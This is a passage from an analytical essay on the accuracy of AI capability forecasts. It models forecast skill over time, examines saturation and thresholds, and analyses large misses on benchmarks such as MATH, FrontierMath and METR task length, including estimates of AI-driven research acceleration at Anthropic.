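The no-change forecast misses the expected growth as well, so its expected squared error is g²h² + V. Skill is one minus the ratio of the two errors, which simplifies to

skill over no-change = g² ÷ (g² + s² + j²/h + qh/3)

At very short horizons the quantity has hardly grown, and the term for jumps (j²/h) is the larger one. As the horizon lengthens, the term for the drifting rate (qh/3) overtakes it. Skill peaks where the two terms are equal, at h = j√(3/q).

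If g is 2 doublings a year and s, j and q are all 0.5 in matching units, skill over a no-change forecast peaks at a horizon of about 1.2 years.

| Horizon | Typical error | Skill over no-change | Skill over trend if the current rate is known exactly | Skill over trend if all later changes in the rate are foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Factor of 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 1 year | Factor of 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
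| 2 years | Factor of 3.2 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 5 years | Factor of 40 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

Skill over a no-change forecast is almost the same at three months and at five years, even though the typical error grows from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 40, because the no-change forecast gets worse at a similar pace. In this example the forecaster always does at least as well as the no-change forecast, and skill takes about 22 years to fall to 0.5. A skill of 0.78 is little help to someone who needs to know what AI will be able to do in five years if the forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of 40.

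A forecaster who only extends the trend is no more accurate than trend extrapolation at any horizon, because both make the same errors. Better knowledge of the current rate helps most at about a year. Foreseeing changes in the rate hardly helps over three months but helps a great deal over five years, although no real forecaster could foresee all of them.

High skill over a no-change forecast also depends on fast growth. If the quantity grows by only half a doubling a year and the uncertainties stay the same, skill at one year drops from 0.86 to 0.27. This may partly explain why participants in the persuasion tournament struggled to beat a no-change forecast across all subjects, many of which moved slowly, while the experts beat it on MATH.

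The model assumes that forecasters are right on average, and on AI they often haven't been. Someone who expects one doubling a year when the trend is two still has a skill of 0.64 at one year over a forecast of no change, but a skill of −1.5 over a forecast that follows the trend. LEAP's forecast for METR task length was wrong in this way because it left out the recent speed-up. Cotra's error was milder. Her forecast was too low by about 0.7 doublings, close to the typical one-year error of 0.8 in the example.

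### Thresholds and saturation

Many questions ask whether a quantity will pass a threshold, and these don't get steadily harder as the horizon lengthens. In the same example, suppose the question is whether the quantity will be above 16 times today's level, or four doublings away, on a certain date. A calibrated forecaster would expect the following results.

| Date | Probability of yes | Skill over a constant 50% | Skill over no-change (0%) |
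|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead | 1% | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 2 years ahead | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 years ahead | 77% | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 5 years ahead | 87% | 0.55 | 0.87 |

Measured against a constant forecast of 50%, skill falls to zero at two years and then recovers. It reaches zero there because expected growth has just reached the threshold, which gives the outcome a 50% chance, and not because the forecaster's knowledge changes at that point. Measured against a no-change forecast, in which the threshold is never passed, skill rises throughout. An analyst could therefore use the same forecasts to report either that skill runs out at two years or that it keeps growing.

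Question writers influence this pattern through their choice of threshold. They tend to set thresholds close to where they expect the quantity to be, because a question is more interesting when its answer looks uncertain. If they do this at every horizon, forecast scores will stay close to 50% as the horizon lengthens.

Saturation has a different effect, because near the top of a benchmark even large errors about AI's underlying ability change the score only slightly. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 20% and the odds of solving a problem double every six months, with the same uncertainties as before. At three months the central forecast is 26%, and one typical error either way gives a range of 23% to 30%. The range widens to 36% to 64% at one year and 55% to 93% at two. At five years it narrows to 86% to 100%, even though the forecaster knows far less about the underlying ability.

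Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecaster who expects this can be nearly right about a benchmark's score in five years without knowing when it will saturate or which abilities AI will have by then. METR task length has no such ceiling, so forecasts of it can keep getting worse at longer horizons, at least while METR has tasks difficult enough to measure it.

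## What caused the largest misses

Forecasts made about a year ahead have ranged from an eighth of a benchmark's actual gain to more than the full gain, so the time horizon can't explain the largest misses. The main possible causes are new methods, faster progress, missing information, forecast ranges that were too narrow, and flawed tests. A useful check on each is to estimate how much of the error would have remained if the forecaster had known the missing fact.

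### How Minerva reached 50% on MATH

Hypermind's crowd missed by 38 points on MATH in June 2022, when Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. Minerva began as PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe training PaLM further on 26 billion tokens, mostly from research papers and web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas intact when cleaning the pages, and consider this dataset the main novelty of their work.

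The test prompt included four worked examples, and the model wrote out each solution step by step before giving an answer. It attempted every problem 64 times, with some randomness, and only its most common final answer counted. This majority voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong attempts are less likely to agree on an answer than right ones.

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote |
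|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | Not given |
| Minerva, 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Minerva, 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva, 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI's davinci-002 | 19.1% | Not given |

The mathematical training added about 25 points to PaLM's score, and voting added another 17. Size and step-by-step reasoning did little by themselves, since PaLM already had both and scored 8.8%. A forecaster who had known in 2021 exactly how large PaLM would be, but nothing about the new methods, would have had no reason to go above the crowd's 12.7%. If that forecaster had also foreseen the effect of the mathematical training, but not the voting, the forecast would have been about 34%, cutting the error from 38 points to 17.

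The training was also easier to foresee than the majority voting. Researchers had shown in 2021 that extra training on code made language models much better at programming. The work on majority voting that Lewkowycz and colleagues drew on dates from 2022, after the forecasts closed.

The best published result also lagged behind what existing models could do. OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already public, scored 19.1% under the same conditions, while the published record was still 6.9%. Even without Minerva, the crowd's forecast was about 6 points below what a publicly available model could score.

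A reader of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) suggested that mathematics scores should be especially prone to jumps, because reliable arithmetic and algebra make many problems solvable at once. For example, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves a seven-step problem 8% of the time, but at 90% per step it succeeds 48% of the time. Forecasters who looked only at final scores would have seen almost no progress until the jump.

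### How reasoning models changed the trend

The jump on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24% in December 2024 came from a change in how OpenAI trained its models. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. OpenAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of o1 and o3. Before answering, these models write long chains of reasoning in which they can try several approaches and catch their mistakes.

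Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shows that little of this gain came from pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news page oaoage, lists his figures for several models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

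| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while pretraining loss hardly changed. That is about 17 months of progress at the 15.5 points a year that Cotra extrapolated for Epoch's own index. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o's loss by about 14 times as much as o3 did, but gained only 10 points on the index. Someone forecasting from pretraining loss would therefore have missed nearly all of o3's improvement, even if they had known every model's loss in advance.

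Knowing that the method existed didn't make forecasts accurate either. OpenAI had already released an early version of o1 when AI Digest opened its survey, but people who answered before the o3 announcement still forecast a FrontierMath score that was far too low. Seeing o3's score cut the error by about two thirds and left forecasts too high instead of too low.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and links this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The early version of o1 came out five months later, so the timing fits only loosely. Either the estimated date is somewhat early or something else started the acceleration.

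Even a temporary acceleration can leave a permanent error in a forecast. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that after two years, task length would be about ten times as great if it doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven. If growth then returned to the old rate, a forecast that assumed that rate throughout would have the right growth rate but remain too low by a factor of about ten.

### Faster progress inside Anthropic

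Between August and October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on the capability index since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks.

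Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes most of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

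If the rate rose by a factor of 1.9, a forecaster who extended the old trend exactly would have predicted 53% of the next year's gain (1 ÷ 1.9). The share would be 71% for a factor of 1.4 and 91% for a factor of 1.1. LEAP's median expert predicted at most 28% of the gain on LiveCodeBench Pro and 41% on METR task length. Even if the pace doubled on both measures, that couldn't fully explain either miss.

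The new acceleration may explain very little of the largest misses, because it hardly appears in public data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The unreleased models rule this out. GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch's public index was close to the existing trend in the autumn, and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is about the same as the rate for 2025. The speed-up that Cotra and LEAP's experts left out of their task-length forecasts came earlier.

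A total's growth rate can also rise when none of its parts is growing any faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. The combined rate rose largely because Anthropic, which had been growing much faster than OpenAI, came to make up a larger share of the total. Forecasting each company separately at a constant growth rate would have captured this effect.

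### Why researchers sped up more than progress did

Capability depends on both the compute used in training and the efficiency with which software turns compute into ability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. If training compute itself grows about 3.5 times a year, roughly the historical rate that *METR Time Horizons* cites, better software contributes about 59% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale:

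ln 6 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.59

In December 2026, Kaplan likewise wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent capability growth. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this limit includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but a forecaster who knew only how much compute went into each model would have missed more than half of the growth.

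These figures also show why researchers must speed up by much more than two times for overall progress to double. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all the extra growth. With s as the factor by which software progress speeds up,

0.41 + 0.59s = 2, so s ≈ 2.7

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reaches a similar range for s, 2.5 to 3. She then assumes that software progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If only labour increases, progress speeds up by the square root of that increase, so labour has to grow by the square of s, or about 7 times. She gives a range of 4 to 9 to allow for uncertainty, then raises her guess to about 10 because the easier ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report being about 12 times as productive.

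This calculation depends on a very simple model, and staff may well overrate their own productivity. It still shows how a true report from inside a company could lead a forecaster to overestimate progress, since the models may improve only twice as fast when researchers work ten times as fast.

### Information forecasters lacked or didn't use

The table gives several forecasters a fact they lacked or didn't use, and compares the original error with the error that would have remained.

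| Forecast | Missing fact | Original error | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind: MMLU, 2023 | GPT-4's unpublished score | 14 points too low | None |
| AI Digest: Cybench, 2025 | The record was already 45%, not 35% | 20 points too low | 10 points too low |
| Cotra: task length, 2026 | The doubling time since 2024 | 16 hours too low | 3 hours too high |

The Cybench row assumes that respondents would have expected the same gain if the starting score had been higher. The last row uses METR's November result, taken as 40 hours.

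An outdated starting value doesn't always increase a forecast's error. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from 55% because AI Digest didn't update its reference figures until several weeks after the survey opened. Epoch AI notes that this would have lowered their forecasts, yet the median forecast was still 7 points too high. If everyone had started from OpenAI's 71.7% for o3, the overestimate would probably have been larger.

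Inside information helps only over fairly short horizons. Someone who knew GPT-4's result in 2022 could have forecast the following June's MMLU score perfectly, but in 2021 no laboratory had a model like Minerva to show forecasters. Insiders can also misjudge their own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, contrary to what the company reported in August.

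Mowshowitz was surprised that the METR result surprised so many people. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. But six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, and people at the leading companies had been saying for some time that progress was fast. The criticism is fair for anyone who forecast in October, but it is harder to apply to forecasts from January, when the acceleration was only about three months old.

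Cotra knew about the faster doubling time, which was public and would have helped her forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she recalls taking it "pretty seriously", but she didn't use it. She also made a smaller mistake by counting from the start of January instead of from Claude Opus 4.5's release in late November. With METR's original doubling time, correcting the date raises the extrapolation only from about 16 hours to 19.

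The explanations that AI Digest's respondents gave for their RE-Bench forecasts also support extrapolation. Epoch AI found that people who forecast a score between 0.9 and 1.2, the range that included the outcome of 1.13, relied somewhat more on past rates of improvement. Those who forecast less than 0.9 mostly gave little reasoning. A few forecast more than 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the highest possible score, apparently without considering that there was a limit.

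### Intervals that were too narrow

Wider intervals would have made some forecasts less overconfident, but they would not have improved the central estimates. Hypermind's median forecast for MATH in 2022 was 38 points too low, and a wider distribution around that median would not have reduced the error.

A reasonable distribution could still have included the result. From the starting score of 6.9%, the crowd's median implied that the odds of solving a problem would roughly double, but they rose almost fourteenfold. The crowd would have put Minerva's score at its 95th percentile if it had given a one-in-twenty chance to an increase at least that large. The odds had risen about twelvefold on LAMBADA, the earlier language benchmark whose score had jumped within a year of its release. One precedent isn't enough to show how often such jumps happen, but it makes a 5% chance look sensible.

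Narrow intervals are a weaker explanation for the later misses. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, about 81% of the 80% intervals on benchmarks contained the outcome, even though the median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low.

### Faults in the measurement

Flawed test items can make a good forecast of ability look too high. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified contain errors, and doubts that these stopped scores from rising above 80%. But errors can also lower scores that are still below the maximum they allow. If a model solves 88% of the sound problems and none of the flawed ones, its overall score is between 79% and 84%, a range that includes the actual record of 80.9%. If forecasters overlooked the flawed problems, that could explain most or all of the survey's overestimate.

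Some respondents probably allowed for flawed problems, since they expected scores to level off at around 90%. Models can also pass some of these problems. The calculation shows only that a miss of 7 points on this benchmark is too small to prove that forecasters expected too much of AI.

Unpublished scores can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was. Nobody reported RE-Bench results for the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and those results might have shown that the forecast was too low.

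When a test runs out of difficult tasks, forecasts that were too low are easier to identify than forecasts that were too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours. That result would show that a forecast of 10 hours was too low, but not whether a forecast of 20 hours was more accurate than one of 60.

### Whether forecasters corrected themselves

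Forecasters predicted 13% of the gain on MATH in 2022 and an average of 90% of the gain on five benchmarks in 2025, but LEAP's experts predicted at most 28% and 41% of the gain on two measures for 2026. These forecasts came from different groups, so they don't show that any one group got better or worse at forecasting.

The 2025 result was also partly due to timing, because the FrontierMath median combined forecasts made before and after o3. Using only the earlier group's forecast for that benchmark lowers the five-benchmark average from 90% to 75%, which is still much better than in 2022.

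Evidence on whether forecasters improve with experience is mixed. Steinhardt did well in 2023 after being surprised in 2022, but Hypermind's crowd missed badly on MMLU in both years. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high, which gave her no reason to expect faster progress in 2026, and her 2026 forecast for task length was too low. Forecasters who correct for last year's error can easily make the opposite error if the pace of progress changes.

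Forecasters can also have good reason not to react to a single surprise. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explains that when two models exceeded his expectations in late 2025, he didn't change his mind much, since some models are bound to be large jumps. He changed it more when Claude Opus 4.6 also exceeded them. Waiting for a second surprise keeps a forecaster from overreacting to luck, but in this case it took a few months, a large part of a one-year horizon.

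The size of a miss clearly depends on who makes the forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd's error was about half the median LEAP expert's, measured against the score the Forecasting Research Institute reported. But people who expect rapid progress don't always give high forecasts. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the forecast AI Digest's respondents made for the end of 2025.

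A change of pace is the better explanation for the misses in mathematics, where nearly everyone's forecasts for 2026 were too low, including those of OpenAI and of people who expected fast progress. It explains less about AI in general. By the autumn, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index was close to the trend Cotra had extended, and Manifold's traders had expected an even higher score. So the groups most comparable to AI Digest's respondents don't seem to have underestimated AI progress overall in 2026.

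Differences in who was surveyed probably explain more of the apparent return to less accurate forecasts on the general benchmarks in 2026 than any decline in forecasters' skill. AI Digest's second survey recruited people in much the same way as its first, so its results can be used to test this once the questions resolve. If its medians also turn out to be far too low, the choice of respondents can't be the main explanation.
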